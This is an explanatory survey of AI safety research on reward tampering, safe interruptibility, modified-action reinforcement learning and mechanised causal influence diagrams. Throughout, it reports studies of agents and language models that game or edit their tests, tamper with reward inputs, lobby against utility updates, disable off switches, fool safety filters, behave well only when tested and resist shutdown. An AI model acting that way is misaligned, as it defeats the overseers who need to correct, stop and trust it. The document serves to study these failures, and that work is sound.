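An agent can feed its reward function false information without changing the function. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. They add a chance node, C, for how the world appears to the reward function, and an observation node, O. Claim 6 is that the path A1 → C2 → O2 → R2 allows an incentive to tamper with the input. In their grid version, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds over its camera lens and then look at the goal area.

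A reward function that examines the agent's whole history of observations and actions could withhold the reward from an agent that changes its reward process. By Claim 7, such a function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably completes the task, because the function could reward only that policy. But designers who knew the right policy could program it directly.

The other solution, which Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to base rewards on the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that has covered its own lens knows that the diamonds are fake. Rewards then depend on the agent's predictive model, so that model needs protection. A TI-considering agent may want to preserve the model (Claim 8), while a TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence it (Claim 9), if the reward function is fixed and the model is private. The solution works only if the reward function can interpret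 the agent's beliefs correctly.

These results are about ideal planners. Everitt and colleagues call for tests of practical algorithms in environments where tampering is possible. REALab, a framework that three of them helped develop in 2020, is meant for such experiments.

### An agent that accepts updates because it is compensated

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) proposes an agent that people can redirect by uploading a new reward function through an input terminal. When they do, the agent receives a one-time reward equal to the value it expected under the old function minus the value it expects under the new one. It therefore has nothing to gain by preventing, delaying or encouraging an update.

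In Holtman's example, an agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. Each step it can make ten petrol cars, worth 2 each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 each. After the sixth step, people upload a new function that gives petrol cars a value of −2. Ignoring the discounting in Holtman's model, the remaining 19 steps were worth 19 × 20 = 380 under the old function and are worth 19 × 10 = 190 under the new one, so the agent receives the difference, 190, as a compensating reward. Its total is 120 + 190 + 190 = 500, the same as if no update had occurred.

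The agent can also make nine petrol cars in a step and spend the rest of its resources on lobbying to delay the update. If each round of lobbying delays the update by one step, an agent without the payment lobbies, because giving up 2 now lets it earn 20 instead of 10 later. An agent with the payment would lose the 2 and gain nothing, and in Holtman's simulations of this example it never lobbies.

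Holtman proves that the compensated agent always chooses the action it would choose if the current function were permanent. It therefore behaves like a TI-ignoring agent, with a side effect that Holtman calls "bureaucratic blindness". In one simulation, the factory stops production just before the update to build extra equipment for petrol cars, and never uses that equipment.

The payment does not always remove the incentive to lobby. In a second example, if people see the factory still making petrol cars after an update, they wait three steps and then disable the equipment. The payment depends on a simulated future in which the agent ignores the update, and that future includes the attack. For an agent with no power to lobby, it is worth 3 × 20 + 16 × 10 = 220, and the payment falls from 190 to 30. The update now leaves the agent worse off, and agents with moderate lobbying power try to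 delay it. Very powerful agents don't, because the simulated agent could hold off the attack by lobbying, which restores the payment.

Holtman's causal influence diagram has separate nodes for the terminal and the rest of the world, and leaves out arrows from the terminal to later states of the world. But Holtman admits that the diagram also fits the uncompensated agent. Because that agent does lobby, the diagram has to contain a path from the agent's actions through the terminal to its rewards. The compensation cancels the incentive to lobby through the numbers in the reward table, which the path criterion does not take into account. An agent can therefore be safe without its diagram showing it. The TI-ignoring agent's diagram does show that the agent is safe, but only because Everitt and colleagues draw the future as the agent imagines it.

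### The chooser is still outside

One complaint about influence diagrams is that they omit the arrow from the agent's action to its reward function. These diagrams answer it by including that arrow. Everitt and colleagues describe reward tampering as a problem of embedded agency because people often count the reward process as part of the agent.

The structural objection still applies because the diagram represents each action as a decision node and leaves out how the agent chooses it. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent can "freely select" its actions, on the grounds that people, animals and robots are essentially free to choose. That is a reasonable approximation for an agent on a grid. But if the planning program ran on the same computer as the reward function, the agent might damage the program while editing the reward function, and the diagram would show only the change to the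 reward function.

In the TI-considering agent's diagram, the arrow from F2 to A2 makes the later chooser's objective a variable that the earlier chooser can influence. The diagram still doesn't represent how the later chooser works, and the modeller assumes that it will optimise whatever objective it receives.

### Whether trained systems pursue reward

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) raises a different objection, which concerns the utility nodes. Turner argues that reward shapes a trained system without necessarily becoming its goal. The essay deals with policy-gradient training, which makes actions that led to reward more likely in similar situations. If a robot receives reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever computations led it to do so, and these were probably about rubbish and bins.

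Suppose the robot later learns that a person delivers the reward by pressing a button. It could press the button itself, but Turner sees no reason why it would want to. Training has never strengthened thoughts about the button, and a robot that cares about tidiness can foresee that rewarding itself for pressing buttons would leave it less interested in tidying up. Training does select for high reward, but it selects equally for everything that reliably accompanies reward, so it need not produce a robot that wants reward. Turner notes that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people who care about that above all else.

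*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) takes the opposite view, describing tampering as the uniquely rational solution for an agent that takes reward maximisation seriously. It adds that such an agent would also want to stop people from switching it off. Turner could accept this as a conditional claim, and agrees that AIXI, which maximises reward by definition, would seize control of its reward. The disagreement is about whether training produces such agents. Everitt and colleagues also make conditional claims, because they define the agent as something that optimises reward. If Turner is right about a particular system, R is the wrong utility node for it, and a path from A1 through F2 to R2 does not show what that system has reason to do.

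Turner has since given up part of the argument. The original essay assumed that a system would form other goals before it knew anything about reward, but language models have read about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner therefore considers reward-seeking more likely than before, but still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously. Turner cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gradually encouraged a model to modify its own reward function, and the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

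#### Models that edit their own tests

Models trained under other conditions have altered their scoring much more readily. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks and rewarded any solution that passed the unit tests. Both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), researchers gave a model write access to its evaluator, and the model replaced the checks in the test function with print statements so that the test always passed.

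In both cases the test file is the implemented reward function, and the models took the route A1 → F2 → R2. *From Rebound to Remedy* stresses that the model was given this access to make the behaviour easy to study, and that ordinary file permissions would be a simpler defence. The danger is greater for agents that improve their own software. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that such an agent keeps its modifications and builds on them, so tampering can accumulate across versions.

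Other cases are harder to classify. A commenter on Turner's later essay mentioned a model that was supposed to speed up a program but overwrote the timer to return zero. Another commenter replied that the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera, and not part of the function itself. They disagree about where to draw the boundary between F and O, and observing the model's behaviour can't settle that.

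The behaviour alone also cannot show what a model's goal is. A model might edit tests to get a high score, or because training has given it a narrow habit of doing so.

#### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separate these explanations by changing a model's beliefs. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on what it thinks its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. If a model cares only about what its users or developers want, changing its beliefs about the grader should make little difference to its behaviour.

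The researchers train two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learns that the grader prefers one style of code while users prefer another, and the other copy learns the reverse. The conflict is necessary because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users share it. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

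gap = rate of style f when the grader wants f and users don't − rate of f when users want f and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained models to please a known authority, and the method identified that authority in most tests.

They then applied the method to four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, while the gaps between other authorities changed little. They also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

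| Snapshot | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late snapshot often kept its promise when the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, and almost always broke it when they said that only the leadership wanted honesty.

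The researchers obtained similar results from Redwood's test-editing models. Training that led gpt-oss-120b to edit tests raised the average gap on one style choice from 33 to 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15. The invented documents never mentioned test files, which suggests the models learned something broader than a habit of editing them.

The evidence has limits, several of which Højmark and colleagues discuss in the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The trend comes from a single training run, most of the tasks were short, and the increase was less clear on two of the four main coding evaluations. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. But if the model had simply become better at absorbing documents, it should have become more responsive to every authority, whereas the change was specific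 to the grader.

These results count against Turner's original expectation that training would rarely strengthen thoughts about reward. They do not show that the models are reward optimisers in Turner's sense, which would mean reliably choosing reward over completing the task when they could have only one. The model that broke its promise did complete the task. The study also does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants approval to avoid being retrained. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that several motives close to reward-seeking are about as plausible as reward-seeking itself and carry different risks.

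R is therefore a better guess for the utility node in a diagram of such a model than Turner's argument suggested, at least late in this kind of training, but it remains uncertain. This uncertainty also limits the proposed remedies. Current-RF optimisation specifies which reward function a planner uses to score simulated futures. A language model trained by policy gradients has no separate planning program in which designers could set that function, so they would have to find a way to train the model to plan as if they had set it.

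## Agents whose chosen actions are overridden or altered

Modelling an action as a decision node assumes that the agent does what it chooses. The mouse on the ice could slip, but the modeller treated the slip as a fact about the floor and put it in the table for the mouse's position. An embedded agent acts through hardware that other things can also affect. A supervisor may take over the controls, a safety program may replace a dangerous command, or a motor may fail. Whether an agent learns to work around such interference depends on how its designers train it.

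### The robot in the rain

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is outside in the rain, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on average, which is less than 0.6, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Its designers chose the right rewards, but their interruptions changed the task. A more capable robot might learn to disable the shutdown button.

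Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy instead of an event in its environment. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as well as it could if no one interrupted it again. An agent that is always stopped at the same point never learns what lies beyond it, so the probability that an interruption takes effect may have to start below one and rise gradually.

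"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning is safely interruptible. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, isn't, but a small change makes it safely interruptible. The paper leaves scheduled interruptions for later work. If someone switches a robot off at two o'clock every night, the robot should prepare for the shutdown, which it can't do if it acts as though the interruption will never come.

### The policy as the decision node

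Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalise this idea to any interference with an agent's actions. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds one element to the ordinary kind, a rule

P_A(a | π, s)

which gives the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. In an ordinary Markov decision process, this is simply π(a | s). Because the rule depends on the whole policy, a supervisor can stop a robot in one place because of what it would do in another, or refuse to let a neural network act until someone has interpreted it. The rule can also represent worn motors, or errors introduced by compressing a network.

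In the matching influence diagram, the actions are chance nodes and the decision node is the policy, Π. The modification rule, here called M, is one of its parents. This simplified version leaves out the first state and all but one of the rewards:

```
    M ................> Π
    |                   |
    +------> A1 <-------+
    |        |          |
    |        v          |
    |        S2         |
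    |        |          |
    |        v          |
    +------> A2 <-------+
             |
             v
             R2
```

The information link from M to Π doesn't mean that the agent has read the rule. It means that training may produce a different policy under a different rule. An agent has a reason to respond to the rule only if M can reach a reward by two routes, one through Π and one that bypasses it. The point where the routes meet shows what kind of response could pay:

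- If they meet at A1, the agent may gain from a policy that avoids triggering the rule, for example by looking harmless to an inspector. Langlois and Everitt call this an *adversarial policy incentive*.
- If they meet at A2, after the agent has influenced S2, it may gain by moving to a state where the rule interferes less, for example by disabling its off switch. This is an *adversarial state incentive*.

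Deleting the arrows from M to the actions removes both incentives.

### Three objectives that come apart

Reinforcement learning algorithms optimise several objectives that lead to the same behaviour in an ordinary Markov decision process. A variant of the warehouse example, with invented numbers and no discounting, shows how an override can make them lead to different behaviour. The robot can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or go outside, which earns nothing. Once outside, it can run with a box for a reward of 1 or walk with it for 0.8. A supervisor stops nine runs out of ten before the robot earns anything.

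*Reward maximisation* compares whole policies by the reward they yield. Going out and running yields 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, going out and walking yields 0.8, and staying in yields 0.6, so the robot goes out and walks. The algorithm doesn't require any information about why running yields so little. Evolution strategies, which try variations of a policy and keep the better ones, optimise this objective.

The other two objectives give each action a value, Q, which is its immediate reward plus the value V of the state it leads to:

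Q(s, a) = reward(s, a) + γ · V(next state)

The learner credits each outcome to the action that the robot executed. A run that the supervisor stops therefore counts as stopping, and running keeps its value of 1 because of the few runs that go ahead. The two objectives calculate V differently:

- *Bellman optimality* uses the highest Q of any action in the next state.
- *Empirical policy value* uses the average Q of the actions that the robot would execute there, after any modification.

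In an ordinary Markov decision process, a robot that chooses the action with the highest Q also executes it. The two versions of V are then equal, and the resulting policy also maximises reward.

With the supervisor present, Bellman optimality still gives the outside a value of 1, the value of running there, so the robot goes out and tries to run. The result is the same whatever the supervisor does, because the calculation doesn't include the modification rule.

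Under the empirical policy value, a robot that would run outside assigns being outside a value of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, so it stays inside. But if it finds itself outside, it still tries to run, because running has a higher Q-value than walking. It accounts for what the supervisor will do at later steps but ignores how the supervisor may change its current action.

| Objective | First choice | Choice if outside | Expected by the calculation | Earned on average |
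|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | go out | walk | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Bellman optimality | go out | run | 1 | 0.1 |
| Empirical policy value | stay in | run | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Reward maximisation corresponds to the full diagram, which allows both adversarial incentives. Bellman optimality corresponds to a diagram that omits the arrows from M to the actions and allows neither incentive. The empirical policy value allows only the state incentive. Langlois and Everitt can draw a diagram for it only by holding the agent's later policy fixed. The complete objective is not a single optimisation problem, because the policy the agent chooses must also be the one it used to calculate the values.

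Sometimes no policy meets that requirement. In one counterexample, an agent has three actions. The first is worth 2, the second is worth −2, and the third gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the start, with a discount factor of 0.9. If the policy chooses the third action with certainty, the environment executes the second instead.

If the agent always chooses the first action, taking the third action once is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the agent should switch to it. Mixing the two actions doesn't help, because the third is still worth more than 2 as long as the agent is not certain to choose it. If the agent is certain to choose the third action, that action is worth only 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, and the agent should switch back.

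### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions on two small grids from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of environments for studying unsafe behaviour. On the off-switch grid, the agent walks to a goal through a square where a supervisor has a 50 per cent chance of stopping it for the rest of the episode. The agent can prevent this by first taking a detour to press a button. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) uses a version of this grid in which an agent that isn't stopped earns 42 by the direct route and 38 by the detour. The risk of a stop lowers the expected reward of the direct route to at most 21, so a reward maximiser presses the button, although the designers want the agent to leave it alone.

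On the whisky grid, a bottle of whisky stands between the agent and the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards a random move replaces the agent's chosen action 90 per cent of the time. The designers want the agent to go round the bottle. Langlois and Everitt shrank the grid to four squares by two to make learning easier. Because random moves reduce the agent's reward less on a small grid, they also biased those moves away from the goal.

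Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms. The objective of Q-learning is Bellman optimality, and that of an evolution strategy is reward maximisation. The other two are versions of Sarsa that differ in the next action they use to update a value. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action that the agent executed, so its objective is the empirical policy value. *Virtual Sarsa* uses an action drawn from the unmodified policy, and Langlois and Everitt prove that this leads to the same solution as Bellman optimality.

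Their appendix reports 10 training runs of 10 million steps for each algorithm on each grid, while their plots show 15 runs and the caption to their results gives 100 million steps. They recorded whether each trained policy first moved towards the button or the bottle, or away from it. According to the appendix, every run of an algorithm ended with the same behaviour:

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
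|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |
| Evolution strategy | yes | no |

No algorithm did what the designers wanted on both grids, because the supervisor and the whisky both replace the agent's chosen actions. Q-learning values the supervisor's square as if the agent will walk straight through it, so pressing the button seems to waste four steps. It also values the drunken state as if the agent will still walk straight to the goal, so the whisky seems to offer extra reward with no downside. An algorithm that accounts for the replacements both presses the button and avoids the whisky.

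Designers can handle both cases correctly by deciding separately how to treat each kind of interference. If the learner records the action that a drunken agent chose, not the one it executed, the stumbling becomes part of the environment, like the mouse's slippery floor. Q-learning would then avoid the whisky while still ignoring the supervisor. This works only when the interference depends on what the policy does in the current state, so it would not work for a supervisor who responds to the policy as a whole.

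*AI Safety Gridworlds* had attributed the difference in behaviour between Q-learning and Sarsa to Q-learning being *off-policy*, meaning it can learn about one policy while following another, and Sarsa being *on-policy*, meaning it cannot. This explanation fails because Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning, whereas the objective does predict the behaviour. In a third environment, where a supervisor tests the agent in simulation before letting it act, the evolution strategy learned to behave well only in the simulation.

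### The optimised diagram and the true one

Langlois and Everitt use influence diagrams to describe what a learning algorithm optimises, which may differ from the causal structure of the world that produces its data. We need a diagram of each to predict how the warehouse robot trained by Q-learning will behave and what it will earn. The diagram of what the algorithm optimises leaves out the supervisor, and we can use it to predict that the robot will go out and try to run. We need the diagram of the true causal structure, which includes the supervisor, to predict that the robot will earn 0.1.

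A missing arrow therefore does not by itself show that a diagram mispredicts the agent. The supervisor does affect the robot's actions, but a modeller who added that arrow and looked for the best policy would wrongly predict that the robot will walk. The robot acts as if its choices pass straight into the world because its training objective is built on that assumption. In this sense, training can make an agent "Cartesian", whatever the agent is physically made of.

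Designers sometimes want such an agent. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) lists "effective disbelief" among its aims, meaning that an agent behaves as if a particular event could never happen. An agent that behaves as if its off switch could never be used has no reason to disable it, just as a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to protect its reward function. But an agent like this doesn't learn from being stopped. The warehouse robot keeps trying to run, so it behaves acceptably only while the supervisor is there.

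The guarantee for Q-learning applies only to algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action, and it requires the agent to keep executing every action in every state, which a strict supervisor might prevent. Langlois and Everitt also tried REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm, on a task where the environment favours whichever actions the policy makes least likely. REINFORCE behaved differently from all the other algorithms, and they left the explanation to future work. Developers commonly use policy-gradient methods to train language models, so the three objectives may not describe those models well.

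The new diagram also leaves the structural objection unanswered. The actions now have conditional probability tables, but the policy is a decision node without one, and the learning algorithm that selects the policy is still outside the graph. Kenton and colleagues later redrew the diagram with mechanism nodes.

### Robots and drones

Robotics engineers face the same problem when they put a safety filter between a learned policy and a robot's motors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asks whether the policy should learn from the action it proposed or the one the robot executed, and warns that a policy trained with a filter may come to rely on it. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends learning values from executed actions, so that the values describe the robot with its filter. Langlois and Everitt's results suggest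 that learning from executed actions is not enough to determine how the agent behaves. Q-learning also records executed actions, but its updates don't account for the filter because they treat the best next action as if it will be executed.

Many engineers want the policy to adapt to the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) treats the filter as part of the environment. It proves that training can then reach the best performance the safety constraints allow, if the filter prevents every violation while interfering as little as possible. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots trained this way learn to avoid unnecessary corrections.

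Adapting to the filter is harmless if acting safely is the only way to avoid it. But Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to fool a filter that was a trained model. An agent can also avoid interventions by abandoning its task. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, trained a simulated lander whose supervisor stopped it if it descended too fast near the ground. When avoiding stops was its only objective, it learned to stay away from the ground.

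Overrides can affect an agent even when its training method ignores them. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) applies the modified-action model to simulated drones that avoid traffic using a learned memory. A supervisor takes over for a second or two and then hands back control. The training method gives the policy no direct credit or blame for the supervisor's actions, but the drone's memory keeps updating during the override. When the researchers copied the memory from an interrupted flight into a matching uninterrupted one, the collision rate rose by 4.6 per cent.

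Erasing the memory at handback made the problem worse, because the drone also lost useful information about the traffic. The best of three new designs, in which the policy received a signal whenever a supervisor had replaced its command, cut the rate of collisions caused by interruptions from 15 per cent to about 4 per cent. Langlois and Everitt's diagram has no arrow from an override to the agent's memory, so it omits an influence that matters in this case.

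### Language models

Gallego gave language models the off-switch and whisky grids. With a fixed prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 pressed the button and drank the whisky, though nobody had told it what the whisky did. After reflecting on its rewards from earlier attempts, it avoided the whisky but still pressed the button, as a reward maximiser would. When it also received a warning after each dangerous step, it learned to avoid both. Gemini 3 Flash gave less consistent results on the off-switch grid. Gallego used only three random seeds. The experiment changed the models' instructions, not their weights, so it shows how they respond to feedback but does not test a training objective.

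A model may also leave an off switch alone by mistake. In tests reported in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well for accepting interruption because it mistook the interruption square for an item to collect and walked into it.

In more realistic settings, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) found that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed not to. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes the resistance in the original version of this experiment to ambiguous instructions, since clearer ones eliminated it. Both studies varied the models' instructions, but neither trained a large model under different objectives to see whether it would then leave its off switch alone.

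## Diagrams that include the policy as a variable

Langlois and Everitt drew the policy as the decision node, so nothing in their graph determines which policy the agent adopts. Other researchers keep the decision node for the choice and add a second node for the decision rule that produces it. The second node can have its own causes and effects.

### A node for every mechanism

A mechanism node stands for the rule by which a variable depends on its parents. For a chance or utility node, this rule is the probability table. For a decision, it is the decision rule. A mechanised causal graph contains the ordinary variables, which researchers call object-level variables, together with a mechanism node for each. Write m(X) for the mechanism node of X. Kenton and colleagues draw the mouse on the ice like this:

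```
     +------------------------+
     |                        |
     v                        |
    m(D) <----- m(X)         m(U)
     |           |            |
     v           v            v
     D --------> X ---------> U
```

Here m(X) is the chance that the mouse keeps its footing, 0.75, and m(U) is the chance that the cheese is on the right, 0.9. The mouse's decision rule, m(D), is to go right. The two arrows into m(D) mean that the mouse would follow a different rule if the ice or the cheese were different.

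The statistician Philip Dawid drew graphs with nodes of this kind in 2002 and called them parameter nodes. He acknowledged that parameter nodes might influence one another but did not study such links. His later survey, *What Is a Causal Graph?* (2024), recommends a related kind of graph, with extra non-random nodes that indicate interventions.

Hammond and colleagues added the links in work that appeared in 2023, after Kenton and colleagues had already built on it. Agents usually choose a decision rule based on everything else in the model, so a decision rule can have arrows from any other mechanism. A "rationality relation" lists the rules an agent might adopt for each setting of those mechanisms. These are usually the rules that maximise expected utility, but a modeller can also describe an agent that settles for a nearly optimal rule.

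Causal modellers often assume that mechanisms do not respond to one another. For instance, the physical law relating altitude to temperature is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. Decision rules break this assumption, as when a mouse changes its rule because the cheese has moved.

The mouse's choice therefore has a cause in the graph, m(D), which has causes of its own. The graph still doesn't show how the mouse arrives at a rule, because a rationality relation specifies only which rules could result.

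### Moving the cheese

Suppose an experimenter moves the cheese, so that it is on the right with probability 0.1 instead of 0.9. The result depends on whether the mouse finds out:

- if it does not, it still goes right and earns 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30
- if it does, it switches to going left and earns 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Hammond and colleagues call an intervention *pre-policy* if agents can take it into account when they choose their policies. It acts on a mechanism node, here m(U), and its effects can travel along the arrow to m(D). A *post-policy* intervention comes after the agents have chosen their policies. It acts on an object-level variable and leaves every mechanism node unchanged.

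For example, if the experimenter moves the cheese in every trial, the mouse can learn where it usually is, but the mouse can't adapt to a single move made after it has finished learning.

The timing matters even more when several agents respond to one another. In an example that Hammond and colleagues take from economics, a worker who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university. A firm sees whether the worker has a degree, but not the worker's type, and decides whether to offer a job. The job is worth 5 to the worker, while going to university lowers the payoff of a hard worker by 1 and of a lazy worker by 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker and loses 1 by rejecting one, and it loses 2 by hiring a lazy worker.

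This game has several equilibria, which are combinations of policies where neither side can gain by changing its own. In one, no worker goes to university and the firm hires only people without degrees. The firm loses nothing by rejecting graduates, because there aren't any.

Suppose someone forces the worker to go to university. If the firm has already fixed its policy, the worker pays for a degree and gets no job, for an average payoff of −1.5. If the firm knows about the change when it chooses its policy, it can't infer the worker's type from a degree. Hiring then earns the firm 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 on average and rejecting earns it −0.5, so it offers the job, and the worker's average payoff is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5.

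Some agents may know about an intervention while others don't. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) builds such cases from four basic operations: changing an object-level variable, changing a mechanism, adding an object-level variable and removing one. A modeller applies the operations in sequence and fixes each agent's policy when the game matches what that agent knows.

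They apply this to the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, each serve one year if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves five years. Normally both defect and serve four years in total. Suppose both will now go free if both cooperate, but only Alice knows this. If Alice expects Bob to cooperate, she no longer has a reason to defect, because she goes free either way. Bob still defects. If Alice cooperates half the time, they serve a total of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.5 years on average. The offer has increased their total sentence because only Alice knew about it.

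### Which mechanisms matter to a decision

A decision rule could depend on every other mechanism in the graph, but usually only some of them matter. Koller and Milch devised *s-reachability*, a graphical test for whether one decision rule matters to another. Hammond et al. and Kenton et al. extended it to every kind of mechanism.

To test whether m(V) matters to a decision D, we can imagine attaching a dial to V that changes its probability table. V is s-reachable from D if knowing the dial's setting could still help us predict the agent's utility downstream of D once we know what the agent observed before deciding and which option it chose. In that case, the mechanised graph has an arrow from m(V) to m(D). Otherwise, the agent has no reason to adapt its rule to the dial. We can answer this from the arrows alone, by the same kind of reasoning that made the burglar irrelevant to the phone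 call once we knew about the alarm.

For the mouse, both the ice and the cheese pass the test. If the mouse can smell the cheese, the cheese's location has its own chance node, L, and a dial on L would change how often the cheese is on the right. But the mouse already knows where the cheese is this time, so the dial's setting gives it no more useful information, and there is no arrow from m(L) to m(D). Following the smell earns 0.75 wherever the cheese usually is. The ice still matters, because the mouse should walk away from the smell if the ice usually carried it the wrong way.

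In the job market, the firm's best rule depends on which workers go to university, and the worker's best rule depends on whom the firm hires. The arrows between the two decision rules therefore form a cycle. Mechanised graphs allow cycles among mechanisms, though not among object-level variables. A graph with a cycle can have several solutions, one for each equilibrium, so a question about the worker's prospects may have several answers.

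### Finding the decision by experiment

A modeller normally chooses in advance which nodes are decisions. Kenton and colleagues instead propose to find them by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

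The procedure starts with a list of object-level variables and mechanisms. For each pair, W and V, the experimenter varies W while holding everything else fixed, and draws an arrow from W to V if V changes.

Some arrows between mechanisms are *terminal*, which means that they show what an agent values for its own sake. An arrow from m(W) to m(V) is terminal if it passes two tests:

- The arrow remains when the experimenter stops W from affecting its children, so V's rule responds to W itself and not to something further downstream.
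- The arrow disappears when the experimenter stops V from affecting its children, so V's rule responds to W only because V has effects.

The arrow from m(U) to m(D) passes both tests. U has no children, so there is nothing to cut in the first test. In the second test, the experimenter always puts the mouse in the right-hand square, whatever it chooses. Moving the cheese then changes the mouse's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.1, but neither choice is better, so the mouse has no reason to change its rule.

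The arrow from m(X) to m(D) fails the first test. The mouse cares about its position only as a way to get the cheese. If it gets the cheese half the time wherever it ends up, it earns 0.5 on any kind of ice, so it stops adapting to the ice.

A node is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves it. The procedure therefore labels D a decision, U a utility and X a chance node, without needing these labels as input.

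This comes close to the graph Abram Demski wanted, in which a reader could recognise an agent from the structure. It also has the apparent backwards causation that Demski suggested looking for, since the arrows into m(D) run opposite to those from D to X and U. Nothing travels back in time, because the mouse can learn about the ice and the cheese from earlier trials.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under several assumptions. Agents must choose optimally whatever the mechanisms are and break ties in a fixed order. Each agent's decisions must lead to its own utilities, separately from those of other agents. The experimenter must be able to replace any mechanism with any deterministic rule, in a way that lets the agents adapt. Only decision rules may have incoming terminal arrows. The modeller can therefore use the experiments to find where the agents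 are, but has already assumed that any agents in the system optimise.

Even the mouse's graph has six nodes, which gives 30 ordered pairs to test, each under many settings of the other nodes. Kenton and colleagues treat their examples as thought experiments, and suggest that software simulations could make real experiments easy to run. Højmark and colleagues ran a real experiment of a similar kind in their study of reward-seeking. They changed what a model believed its grader rewarded and measured how the model's behaviour changed.

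### The supervisor's diagram, redrawn

Kenton and colleagues redraw Langlois and Everitt's diagram with the robot's choice, D1, and the action it executes, X1, as separate object-level variables. The supervisor's rule becomes the mechanism m(X1), and an arrow from m(X1) to m(D1) shows that the robot's decision rule adapts to the supervisor's. The new diagram has no information link from the override to D1, because the robot can't see whether the supervisor will step in this time. A reader could take the information link in the original diagram to mean that it can.

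An experiment based on the new graph could also tell training methods apart. Suppose engineers train the warehouse robot once with the supervisor and once without. A reward maximiser learns to walk when the supervisor is present and to run otherwise, so its graph has the arrow from m(X1) to m(D1). A robot trained by Q-learning tries to run in both cases, so its graph lacks the arrow. But this robot doesn't choose optimally when the supervisor is present, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the procedure will label its diagram correctly.

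### One diagram with two meanings

Everitt, Carey and colleagues concluded that a recommender system has no incentive to manipulate a user's opinions if its utility comes from clicks predicted by a model of the original user. Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, point out that this conclusion depends on how the developers built the model.

Developers commonly train such a model on records of how people responded to earlier recommendations. Suppose angry posts made readers angrier, and angrier readers clicked more. The model then predicts many clicks for angry posts, and the recommender learns to choose them. If angry posts had calmed readers and led them to click less, the records would have been different, and so would the predictions and the recommender's policy.

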